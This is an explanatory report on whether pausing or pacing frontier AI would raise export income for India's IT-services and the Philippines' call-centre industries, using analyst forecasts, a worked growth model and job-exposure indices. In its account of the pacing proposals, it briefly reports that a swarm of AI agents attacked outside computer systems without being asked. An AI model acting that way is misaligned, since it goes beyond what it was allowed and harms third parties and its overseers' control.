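# Would a Pause in Frontier AI Help Countries That Export IT Services and Call-Centre Work?

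## What these countries export, and which limits on AI are proposed

Outsourcing means paying another company to do work that a firm's own staff could do. When that company is in a poorer country, the work becomes an export. For example, a bank in New York pays a firm in Bengaluru to maintain its payment software, which brings dollars into India. India and the Philippines have each built a major export industry this way. India mainly sells IT services, which include writing, testing, running and maintaining software for client companies. The Philippines mainly sells business process outsourcing (BPO), which is routine office work such as payroll, insurance claims and, above all, customer support.

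AI can now do part of the IT services and call-centre work that these countries export. The heads of some companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, have begun to argue for slower progress. A slowdown might protect the exporters if it applied to the tools that compete with their staff, but most of the limits now under discussion would leave those tools in use.

### How outsourcing earns money

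The trade depends on a wage gap. *The great IT reset* (Singh, 2026) describes how Indian firms for decades placed skilled engineers on clients' projects at a fraction of Western labour costs and earned revenue in proportion to the number of people on the job. The client spends less than it would on staff at home, and the supplier keeps the difference between what the client pays for an engineer and what the engineer costs.

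The type of contract determines who gains when the work gets faster. Under "time and materials", the client pays for hours worked, so fewer hours mean a smaller bill. Under a fixed price, the client pays one sum for a defined job, and the supplier keeps any saving until the contract comes up for renewal. Under a few contracts, the client pays for a result, such as quicker loan approvals at a bank. UnearthInsight, a Bengaluru consultancy that Singh cites, estimates that about 60% of the Indian industry's work is still billed by the hour and 40% by outcome. That 40% presumably includes ordinary fixed-price work, because at Coforge, a mid-sized Indian firm, 43% of projects have a fixed price but only 6–7% of revenue depends on outcomes.

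Suppliers widen their margin by staffing projects as a pyramid, with many junior employees under a few senior ones. In a hypothetical team of ten, the client pays $30 an hour for each person, while the two seniors cost the firm $25 an hour each and the eight juniors cost $10 each. The team brings in $300 an hour and costs $130, which leaves $170 for offices, sales staff and profit. The juniors account for $160 of that. If an AI coding tool lets eight people do the job and two juniors leave, revenue falls by a fifth, to $240 an hour. The wage bill falls only to $110, so the surplus shrinks by nearly a quarter, to $130. Under a fixed-price contract, the client would still pay $300 and the surplus would rise to $190.

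The size of the cut in this example is realistic. UnearthInsight estimates that some contracts already need 20–25% less work, so a job once worth $100 might now bring in $75 to $80. Clients pay less because AI lets suppliers do the same work with less labour, a fall in price known as AI deflation.

The pyramid is also how the industry trains people. Juniors learn on simple tasks, and some become the senior staff of the next decade. In *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, a column on Philippine outsourcing, Punongbayan warns that firms that automate the simple tasks may still demand experienced workers while weakening the training that produces them.

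Customer support exports also depend on lower wages, but clients can move this work more easily than software work. The supplier that builds a software system has an advantage in winning the later work of maintaining and replacing it, whereas a client that finds a cheaper way to answer calls can move a share of them without rebuilding anything. India's best-known exporters, such as Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro, are Indian companies. The Philippine industry grew from the early 2000s, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, when governments offered tax incentives and promoted the country as an English-speaking alternative to India. Foreign groups such as Accenture, Concentrix and Teleperformance then built large campuses there, so much of what the Philippines earns from the trade is wages, rents and local taxes, while the profits belong to foreign owners.

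### How large the two industries are

Singh, writing in November 2026, puts the revenue of India's industry at $315 billion, including sales within India, and its workforce at nearly 6 million. Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026) reports a September 2026 estimate by the Dutch bank ING that software service exports earn India about $205 billion a year and support some 5.8 million workers. Those earnings are equivalent to about 5.2% of gross domestic product (GDP). Exports of business services, which include accounting, engineering, research and analytics, add about 3.3%, for a total of about 8.5%.

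The usual source for the Philippines is the industry association, IBPAP, which counts software and BPO together as "IT-BPM". Punongbayan reports IBPAP's 2025 figures as $40 billion in revenue and about 1.9 million workers, 1.68 million of them in contact centres and business process management. So nearly nine in ten workers in the Philippine industry do support or back-office work. Revenue per worker is about $21,000 in the Philippines and about $53,000 in India. The two industries' figures are not fully comparable, but a gap this wide mostly reflects the higher price of software work.

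The BBC report puts the industry's share of Philippine GDP at about 10% without stating what it counts. If it means revenue, the figure looks high, because $40 billion is a tenth of $400 billion and the Philippine economy has been larger than that for some years. Revenue also overstates the industry's share because it includes what call centres spend on electricity, rent and software licences, which is counted under other industries in GDP. A share based only on value added, meaning wages, profits and taxes on production, would be lower, while one that added the shops and landlords who depend on call-centre wages would be higher.

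### Three kinds of limit

AI developers first train a model, which takes months of computing on specialised chips, and then deploy it, which means letting customers use it. A limit can apply to either step, and its effect on an exporting country depends heavily on which step it restricts.

A pause is a temporary, agreed halt to training models more capable than those that exist. After a pause began, an American insurer could keep using all its current AI tools. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. Both would stay on sale, as would rival products. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, would remain on private machines and could not be recalled. The insurer could also keep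 integrating these models into its claims system. That slow work needs no new model, and it is a large part of what economists call diffusion, the spread of existing technology through firms.

Existing AI models can already help a company replace software it buys. While Anthropic was holding back its next model, it was replacing outside software with its own programs, and it reported that Claude had sped up the work. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on the news, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

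Pacing slows the improvement of frontier models without stopping it. The insurer would again notice nothing the day after, but the model it expected in spring would arrive in autumn. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* counts limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate AI research, as pacing. It excludes rules that make developers hold finished models back for safety tests, because capabilities inside the laboratories would keep growing. The distinction matters a good deal for safety but little to a call centre in Cebu, whose clients would wait for the next model in both cases.

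A deployment limit is a rule on where or how existing AI may be used, and it can take a tool away overnight. Which tools remain depends on the wording. A law requiring banks to let customers speak to a person would give support jobs some protection but would not protect programmers. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts. A lasting rule like that would hurt an exporter because its engineer in Pune would lose the tool while the client's American staff kept it.

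### Where the proposals stand

The present debate dates from 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among democratic countries, and then with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training" and that progress "will still seem fast".

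The essay includes economic disruption in its list of AI risks but not in its two reasons for slowing down. Under this plan, a slowdown would last as long as the safety work required, regardless of how long an outsourcing firm needs to retrain its staff.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Mynavi News describes the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend, before a developer may use a much more capable model to help improve the next generation. The wait applies to research inside the laboratory, so by itself it would not stop the developer from selling the new model to an insurer or an outsourcing firm in the meantime.

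The fifth principle is stronger because it would let authorities block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This would act as a pause for a developer that could not meet the standard, but it would apply to each company separately, and a company could end it by making those improvements.

Anthropic also announced that it had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next model, and that it would try a 14-day version of the speed limit. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The Tech Trenches post objects that nobody outside the company can check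 either date and that Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October. Its last objection, which matters most for the exporters, is that Anthropic's products kept shipping throughout.

The delay also has to be weighed against the faster pace of AI development. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. Halving that rate would return it to about its late-2025 level.

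OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its own proposal for conditional pacing on the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

A full pause has fewer and less powerful backers. Scientific American reported that Anthropic floated a "global coordination mechanism" earlier in 2026 to slow or even pause development, but Amodei's November essay calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause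 AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that he wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium.

The US government opposes slowing AI development. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that President Donald Trump sees AI as a contest with China that the US would lose through regulation, and The Indian Express quotes him calling fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". His administration has accepted a voluntary accord on internal controls. On 3 December officials met the six signatory companies and set dates for it, with an external auditor due by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with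 signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concerns the pace of development. Congress could still change the US position. Senators are considering bills that would let courts block the release of the most dangerous models, and Lotz notes that calls for restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

Trump's argument about China is open to dispute. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind the Americans, and estimates that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if they could not follow American work so closely. If so, slowing American development would also slow China's, and America would probably keep a smaller lead. But an outsourcing client does not need the best model. If American products stalled for a year, it could buy Chinese ones that were still catching up.

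China's government has not endorsed a slowdown either. Two days after Amodei's first essay, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fear-mongering" and confrontation would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The foreign minister, Wang Yi, was warmer in October. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), he calls for China and the United States to discuss global rules and keep AI under human control, without mentioning the speed of AI development. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, was blunter. He told a forum in Hong Kong after the November essays that "development is paramount," according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.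 He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals.

After their September summit, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Free Press Journal describes the status of both as unclear, and the officials expected to follow up do not appear to have met to discuss them in November. Both are bilateral, so neither India nor the Philippines takes part.

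## When slower AI progress would raise export income, and when it would lower it

A pause would leave today's AI models on sale, so it could protect exporters only from price cuts that depend on better models. It would also delay some new work, because Indian IT firms earn a growing part of their revenue by installing AI for clients, and some of those projects depend on better models too. A pause would therefore raise export income only if the losses it prevented were larger than the income it delayed.

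### The condition for a gain

Suppose an exporting country loses g percent of its export revenue each year to AI deflation and gains n percent from new AI-related work, such as connecting a model to an insurer's claims records. If nothing slows AI down, it changes export growth by n − g percentage points a year.

Only part of each flow depends on future models. Let s be the share of g that needs models nobody has built yet, and let u be the share of n that needs them. During a pause, the country still loses (1 − s)·g a year and still gains (1 − u)·n. Comparing this with the path without a pause gives the change in yearly growth:

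s·g − u·n

A pause raises export income only if s·g is greater than u·n. If existing models could already do everything that is pushing prices down, s would be zero and a pause would give exporters no relief from falling prices. If all the new work were installing existing models, u would be zero and exporters would lose none of that work to a pause.

Another way to write the condition is s/u > n/g. Most analysts think g is larger than n at present, so a pause could help even if s were somewhat smaller than u. Pacing would shrink both terms. If it shrank them by the same proportion, the effect would be smaller but in the same direction.

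### What Kotak expects from a slowdown

Kotak Institutional Equities, an Indian brokerage, examined this question in September 2026, after Amodei's first essay. Its analysts expect AI to reduce IT services firms' revenue growth by about 3–3.5% a year between FY27 and FY29 (April 2026 to March 2029), according to Financial Express. Kotak calls the figure net, so it corresponds to g − n.

Other estimates are close. Nomura, a Japanese investment bank, expects AI-led price deflation to reduce Indian IT revenue by 3–4% in FY27, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). The Telegraph India's *AI deflation and global slowdown weigh on IT services growth outlook FY27* reports estimates of 3–5% from C. Vijayakumar, chief executive of the Indian firm HCLTech, and 2–3% from outside analysts. The last two ranges seem to describe lost revenue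 before any gain from new AI work, which makes them estimates of g alone.

Kotak thinks a significant slowdown could ease the pressure in the medium term, mainly through fixed-price contracts that last several years. To agree on a price, the supplier and the client have to guess how much faster the work will become. The Tribune's *AI could drive 3-3.5% annual revenue deflation in Indian IT services*, which covers an August report by Kotak, describes clients who demand the savings from future AI upfront, so expected AI progress is already pushing prices down. If both sides expected slower progress, suppliers could promise smaller savings and the price would fall less at renewal.

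Suppose a client renews a contract worth $100 million a year, and both sides expect AI to cut the labour by 30%. The client will ask for a price near $70 million. If a pause lowered the expected saving to 15%, the price might be nearer $85 million. But a supplier that had signed at $70 million just before the pause would be worse off, because it would have promised savings from models that never arrived. It would have to pay extra staff to do the work until the contract ended.

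Kotak calls a slowdown "a double-edged sword" because it could also make new uses of AI less viable, which would reduce the u·n term. The brokerage adds that deflation could increase if progress slowed more in other tasks than in software engineering. This could happen in the formula because coding tools would keep improving and the price of programming would keep falling, so a pause would prevent little of g. Meanwhile, the new projects that suppliers hope to sell, in areas such as finance or logistics, would stall without good enough models, which would shrink n and raise net deflation.

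It is hard to say how likely that uneven slowdown is. Much of the research that Anthropic's proposed speed limit would cover is programming, so the limit might slow coding tools at least as much as other tools. But a computer can check whether a program runs, which makes coding one of the easier skills to keep improving on a limited budget.

Kotak considers a major slowdown unlikely because laboratories around the world would have to coordinate, and Chinese developers have little reason to slow down while they are behind. American developers have reasons to continue as long as they can manage the safety concerns and raise money. Kotak also mentions that a funding shortage could slow progress. Unlike an agreed pause, a shortage severe enough to stop training runs would probably also reduce the technology budgets of exporters' clients.

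### A worked example

India exported $221.4 billion of software services in the year to March 2026, according to the Reserve Bank of India survey reported in Mint's *India's software exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 billion in FY26*. (ING's figure of about $205 billion matches the survey's total for the year before.) This example assumes g is 5% and n is 1.75%. The difference, 3.25%, is the midpoint of Kotak's range, but the split between g and n is assumed, as are all the values of s and u below. The example leaves out every other source of growth.

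Without a pause, AI shrinks exports by 3.25% a year, to $207.2 billion after two years. If half of the 5% yearly loss and half of the 1.75% yearly gain depend on models that nobody has built yet, a pause raises yearly growth by 1.625 percentage points (0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1.75). Exports then fall to $214.3 billion instead, so by the end of the second year India earns about $7.0 billion a year more than it would without a pause.

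When s is 0.2 and u is 0.8, the sum is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1.75, or −0.4 points. Annual exports end at $205.5 billion, about $1.7 billion lower than without a pause.

| s | u | Change in yearly growth (percentage points) | Yearly exports after two years, compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.625 | $7.0 billion higher |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.65 | $2.8 billion higher |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.125 | $0.5 billion higher |
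| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | $1.7 billion lower |

With these values n/g is 0.35, so a pause lowers export income only if s is less than about a third of u. That threshold depends on the assumed split between g and n. A g of 8.25% and an n of 5% would fit Kotak's net figure equally well, and n may well be higher than 1.75%. Nomura expects AI-related business to grow from about 10% of Indian IT revenue to 15–20% by March 2028, which would add several per cent of revenue a year. Some of that business replaces or relabels older work, so the true n is smaller than the raw increase. With the larger pair of values, the pessimistic case costs India $9.9 billion a year instead of $1.7 billion. The case where s equals u does not change, because it depends only on the difference between g and n.

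Kotak's rate describes the revenue of IT services firms, but only $147 billion of the $221.4 billion comes from IT services. The rest is $56 billion of BPO, $12 billion of engineering and $6.4 billion of software products. Public limited companies, the legal form of large listed exporters such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys, earned only $81.7 billion of the total, while private limited companies earned $134.6 billion. Many of the private companies are probably global capability centres, which multinationals own and run in India to do their own technology and back-office work. These centres have no outside clients to demand discounts, although their owners can still employ fewer people. If Kotak's rate applied only to the public companies, the gain would shrink from $7.0 billion to $2.6 billion and the loss from $1.7 billion to $0.6 billion.

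### How much depends on models that do not exist yet

Nobody appears to have measured s or u directly. The best sign that s is above zero is how analysts react to new models. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 11% higher than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability. According to *AI Disruption Risks for IT Firms* (2026), the Indian brokerage Kotak warned that the new model raised the risk of deflation for firms that do a lot of application development. Systematix Institutional Equities, another Indian brokerage, also expects rapid model progress to deepen deflation in the near to medium term, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026).

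Kotak's forecast has changed less than its warnings. It gave 3–3.5% a year in June and repeated the figure in August and September, although stronger models came out in between. One explanation is that new models matter less than how quickly companies adopt them. Another is that Kotak had already assumed steady progress, in which case a pause would lower the forecast.

The timing of contract renewals suggests a fairly low s for the next year or two. Nomura reports that AI-related savings for clients have reached 25–40%, compared with the usual renewal discounts of 15–25% before AI. Contracts expire in different years, so clients cannot demand these savings on all of them at once. If a fifth of revenue came up for renewal each year and AI deepened the discount by 10–15 percentage points, suppliers would lose 2–3% of revenue a year, close to the forecasts. Nomura adds that a large part of the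 business has already gone through one round of cuts, and that deflation has stopped accelerating. A pause that began now would come too late for those contracts but would affect the next round.

Cheap open-weight models lower s further. Kotak points to V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It has 552 billion parameters but is cheap to run because it uses only 8 billion of them to read each piece of text and 16 billion to write it. It performs about as well as some frontier models on one programming benchmark, Terminal Bench 2.1, but trails on the newer Terminal Bench 4.0. A client that could not afford a frontier model for routine maintenance can now use something similar for less, so an existing model can cause deflation that once needed a future one. A pause limited to American laboratories would prevent even less of the deflation, because Chinese models would keep improving.

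As the table shows, if cheap models cut s from 0.5 to 0.2 and left u at 0.5, the gain would fall from $7.0 billion to $0.5 billion. But Kotak expects cheaper models to create new demand as well as deflation. If they also lowered u to 0.2, the gain would be $2.8 billion.

Most descriptions of the new work imply that u is low. Kotak's August report lists data engineering, redesigning workflows, security, testing and connecting AI to old systems. Kotak expects significant activity in 2027, speeding up in 2028. Free Press Journal's *Indian IT nears AI-led revival* similarly argues that companies are moving from building AI capacity to proving that it pays, and need a lot of outside help to do so. A supplier can do nearly all of this with models already on sale. Kotak also sees new business in safety, since companies will need systems that monitor AI agents and keep audit trails.

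There is some evidence on the other side. Shubham Rathore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told The Telegraph India that clients had abandoned many early generative AI projects. If the clients gave up because the models made too many mistakes, better models would revive those projects and u would be high, but a new model would not help much if the problem was disorganised data.

Indian stock analysts disagree about how clients would react. Kunal Bajaj and Shreya Mehra of Choice Institutional Equities think some clients have put off AI projects because they fear buying technology that will soon be obsolete. Slower progress would encourage these clients to start spending again, which would make u negative. Vinit Bolinjkar of the brokerage Ventura says slower progress could just as easily delay the AI budgets that Indian firms are chasing. *Infosys, TCS to HCL Tech* (Goel 2026) reports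 both views. Both could be right at different times, if cautious clients return in the first months of a pause and new projects become scarce later.

On this evidence, both shares look low for a pause of a year or two. This suggests India would gain perhaps a few billion dollars, though a small loss is quite possible. The effect also depends on what existing models can do in real workplaces, which trials have measured more directly.

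### A pause delays the losses

The $7.0 billion in the example is a yearly rate at the end of a two-year pause, and India might not keep earning it. Developers could keep buying chips and improving their methods while training was on hold, so capabilities might catch up quickly afterwards. If exports then returned immediately to their old path, the total gain would be the extra revenue from the pause itself, $3.6 billion in the first year and $7.0 billion in the second. That $10.6 billion is about $1,800 for each of the 5.8 million workers that ING counts. Only part of it could pay for retraining, because it is revenue rather than profit.

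Even a temporary delay can help workers a lot, because changing occupation takes time. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) estimates how wages and job moves responded to earlier automation. Moving to other work offset about half of the wage loss. The gains from moving came early while the wage losses built up gradually, so workers had time to move before the losses grew. The paper concludes that workers would have much less opportunity to do this if AI progressed rapidly. A pause would give a junior tester in Chennai a few more years to move into another kind of work, provided that such jobs exist and somebody pays for the training. It would help her far less if her employer kept hiring testers as before and postponed the cuts.

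The effect of a pause also depends on when it starts. In August, Kotak expected deflation to outweigh new AI revenue until March 2028 and the balance to shift in about FY2029. In September, it extended the period of net deflation through FY2029. Nomura thinks the drag could start to ease within two or three quarters. Once n exceeds g, a pause with s equal to u lowers export income. A two-year pause starting in April 2027 could protect Indian firms in a bad year and then hold back their recovery. Contracts also adjust slowly, so some of the relief would arrive only after the pause had ended.

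### Why one exporter cannot do this alone

The calculation so far assumes a limit that applies to everyone. An exporting country acting alone could not pause frontier AI development, because companies elsewhere build the models its firms use. It could only restrict how its own firms use AI, which would probably lower its export income.

If India told its IT firms to use less AI to protect jobs, a client with a $100 million contract might receive a bid of $100 million from an Indian firm and $70 million from a foreign rival that uses AI freely. The Indian firm would then lose the whole contract instead of 30% of its value. According to Kotak's August report, clients already use competition among suppliers to get a larger share of the savings. A client that dislikes every bid can also bring the work in-house.

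Individual firms face the same problem. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which automation reduces workers' purchasing power, and with it demand for every firm's products. Each firm keeps all its own savings from automating but bears only part of the damage, so firms automate more than is good for them as a group. Lower wages can reduce the damage, but they don't solve the problem because they don't change the share of it that each firm takes into account.

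Indian exporters have even less reason to hold back than the firms in that model. About 86% of their sales go to the United States and Europe, so when an engineer in Hyderabad loses her job, her lost spending hurts local shops and landlords much more than the exporters.

A global pause avoids the bidding problem because no supplier gets a better model than its rivals. But suppliers could still compete on price with the models they already have, and much of the saving from those models would go to clients.

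### Whether cheaper software creates enough new demand

Revenue depends on both the price of work and how much of it clients order. Cognizant, an American company with most of its staff in India, used AI to rebuild a transport management system for the logistics firm Odyssey at a net saving of 37%, according to webindia123. If prices fell by that much, clients would have to order about 59% more work to keep a supplier's revenue the same.

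Demand for software could plausibly grow a good deal, since most large companies have old systems they would replace if the price were low enough. Analysts in The Telegraph India's *AI productivity gains rattle Indian IT services but analysts see transition* compare AI with the move to cloud computing in 2016–2018, which hurt some older services before it created new kinds of spending. The comparison is imperfect because moving a company to the cloud took a lot of labour that suppliers could charge for, while AI reduces the labour in new projects as well as old ones. An unnamed executive told the newspaper that a testing job which once took 100 engineers six months might now take ten engineers two months, or one-thirtieth of the billable time. This is one executive's illustration and probably an extreme one, but on those figures a client who pays by the hour would have to commission thirty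 such projects to match the old bill.

The extra money may also be spent on things other than services. Kotak observed in April that total technology spending was accelerating but most of the increase went to chips, AI models and AI software, according to LatestLY's *IT Services Growth to Stay Range-bound at 3 Per Cent*.

Demand could still grow during a pause. Systematix expects new projects as the price of tokens falls. Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process, and developers usually charge by the token. Competition and better chips could keep lowering that price even if the models stayed the same.

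Customer support is different because a bank that pays half as much per call has no reason to want twice as many calls, although it might offer longer opening hours or more languages. The Philippines should therefore have a lower n than India. Kotak also expects customer support and application development to see the heaviest deflation, which means a high g. A high g and a low n make a pause more attractive, provided that s is well above zero. If existing models can already handle most of the calls that AI will ever take, the Philippines gains little from a pause.

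By Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz's test, a new technology raises wages if it makes employers want more labour at the old wage, and lowers wages if it makes them want less. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) argues that labour-saving progress could reduce what poorer countries receive for their exports and leave some of them worse off in absolute terms. A government can tax the winners and compensate the losers within its own country, but no government has the power to do that when the winner is an American insurer and the loser is a town in the Philippines. The risk of an uncompensated loss is the strongest economic reason for an exporting country to want slower progress, even if the world as a whole gains from faster progress.

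### Owners and workers

Export income can rise while wages from exports fall. So far, Indian firms have protected their profit margins largely by spending less on employees. In the June quarter of 2026, their measures included layoffs, delayed pay rises and lower variable pay, according to Financial Express' *Why IT sector may face tough year ahead*. A weaker rupee also helped, because firms earn dollars and pay most wages in rupees. *India IT Sector Growth Muted Over AI Disruptions* (2026) reports that the rating agency Crisil expected a 5–7% fall in the rupee to support growth this year, and expected hiring to stay weak while firms defended their margins.

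Who would gain first from a pause depends on the type of contract. Under hourly contracts, firms would have a reason to keep more staff if the pause kept billed hours from falling. Under fixed-price contracts, a firm could use existing AI to cut its costs while the pause made the next price cut smaller, and its owners would keep the extra profit. Workers would share in that profit only if competition for staff forced firms to raise pay, which is unlikely when hiring is weak.

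*Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models how each industry's revenue is divided among three groups. Owners receive a fixed share, workers receive a share that depends on how many tasks they still do, and foreign AI suppliers receive the rest. If the owners' share is 30% and AI takes over a fifth of the tasks, the workers' share falls from 70% to 56%, and 14% goes abroad. Revenue would then have to grow by 25% to keep total wages the same, whereas the owners gain from any growth.

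In the model, exporters can also benefit more from AI than firms that serve the home market. An accounting firm with local customers that pays for foreign AI agents sends money abroad without bringing any in, whereas an exporter can use the agents to lower its costs, expand, and earn the dollars to pay for them. Using Brazilian data, Levy Yeyati finds that wider use of agents by exporters is certain to reduce national output if foreign suppliers keep more than about 66% of the saving, compared with about 15% for local services. These results apply when wages have already fallen as low as workers will accept.

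Brazil's economy differs considerably from India's, so the exact thresholds may not apply to India. The results also take the world price of exports as given, but the price of outsourcing is falling. Levy Yeyati notes that when export prices fall, an economy needs more growth to preserve its income. The effect of a pause also depends on how much of the saving AI suppliers keep. If a few American companies kept most of it, slower adoption would protect India's national income. If cheap open-weight models kept that share low, exporters could gain more by expanding, and a pause would reduce that growth.

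Much of the industry's profit in the Philippines goes to foreign owners, so a pause that raised margins without saving jobs would bring the country little more than some extra tax revenue.

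## Estimates of how much of the exported work AI could do

Economists estimate how much of a country's work AI could do by building an exposure index. The index scores each occupation by how far AI could perform or speed up its tasks, then combines the scores into a national figure, which news reports often present as a number of jobs at risk. The national figures cover farmers, shopkeepers and civil servants as well as call-centre agents, so export jobs have to be separated out before the figures can help answer a question about exports.

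### How an index is built

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, produces one widely used index. Its researchers developed the method in 2023 and refined it in 2025, according to UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025). They started from Polish data that divide occupations into 29,753 tasks (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, *The Jagged Global Economy*, 2026). They asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 tasks, had experts review the answers, and trained a model to predict scores for the rest. They then combined the task scores into a score for each occupation.

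The table applies the method to a customer-service agent at a bank. The tasks and numbers are invented. Scores range from 0, meaning AI cannot help with the task, to 1, meaning AI could do all of it.

| Task | Score | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Answering routine questions about an account | 0.8 | 20% |
| Finding the customer's records | 0.9 | 10% |
| Writing up the call | 0.9 | 10% |
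| Handling a complaint | 0.4 | 40% |
| Deciding whether to waive a fee | 0.2 | 20% |

The unweighted average of the scores is 0.64. Weighting them by time lowers the result to 0.54, because complaints take up much more of the day than paperwork. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) presents an index that other researchers can recalculate, and it weights scores using time shares from surveys.

Neither average reflects how an occupation's tasks depend on each other. Murugan and colleagues cite researchers who argue that two occupations with the same score can fare differently if one of them has a bottleneck task that AI cannot do. Wages may also depend on how much skill the remaining tasks require. If AI answered the routine questions, the bank would need fewer agents but might pay more for people who are good with angry customers. The bank could hire less experienced people and pay them less if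 AI coached agents through complaints.

To produce a national figure, Murugan and colleagues multiply each occupation's score by the number of people who do that work, add up the results and divide by total employment:

national exposure = Σ(workers × score) / Σ(workers)

National scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. India scores 0.22 for men and 0.20 for women, while the Philippines scores 0.22 for men and 0.30 for women. White-collar workers' share of employment explains 91% of the variation between countries, so a national score mostly reflects what share of workers have office jobs.

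### What the main estimates count

The best-known Philippine estimate, from an ILO brief covered in BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026), is that 12.7 million workers, or 27.2% of the workforce, are exposed to generative AI. Only 3.6% of jobs were in the highest exposure category, where the risk of displacement is greatest. In the Manila region, where many outsourcing firms have their offices, about two in five jobs were exposed. "Exposure does not mean jobs will disappear overnight. Most will not," the ILO's country director, Khalin Hassan, said in Context.ph's *GenAI exposure puts Philippine jobs at risk*.

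The ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (July 2026) estimates, from 2023 labour data, that 28.1% of Philippine workers are in occupations with more than minimal exposure to generative AI. This includes many people whose work AI might change only slightly. The Philippine share is well below Singapore's 42.2% and slightly above the ILO's worldwide figure of about 25%, which comes from *Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025).

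Some researchers try to separate workers whom AI would help from workers whom it might replace. *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, adds a score for complementarity, which is high when AI is likely to make a worker more productive. It finds that about a third of Filipino workers are highly exposed to AI and that about 60% of those also have high complementarity. The rest of the highly exposed group, roughly 13% of all workers, have less protection. Business process outsourcing (BPO) has the highest proportion of jobs at risk of displacement of any sector.

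BusinessWorld's report on the IMF's work also cites a much more alarming ILO figure, that 89% of the BPO workforce faces a high risk of automation. The figure appears to come from a 2016 study, several years before ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence about current AI models.

The main source for developing countries as a group is the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries and complement another 16.2%. In high-income countries, it could automate 14.2%. The report calls the 4.5% "amenable to automation", which refers to what is technically possible. The World Bank's press release, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), describes the same jobs as "at risk".

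The World Bank and the ILO probably use different thresholds for "high" exposure. If their thresholds were the same, the World Bank's 4.5% and the ILO's 3.6% would make the Philippines less exposed than the average developing country, which is hard to believe of a country with so many office jobs.

The World Bank also compares six versions of the leading indices and finds correlations between 0.55 and 0.91. This agreement is better evidence of which occupations rank highest than of whether the scores are right, because most of the indices use similar methods and could share the same mistakes.

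### Why exports can be more exposed than the workforce

Office and knowledge work accounts for 14% of jobs in India, compared with 61% in the United States, according to Murugan and colleagues. But Indian white-collar workers earn 30.4% of the country's wages. An index weighted by wages would therefore count their work about twice as heavily as one weighted by jobs, and an index weighted by export income would count it more heavily still.

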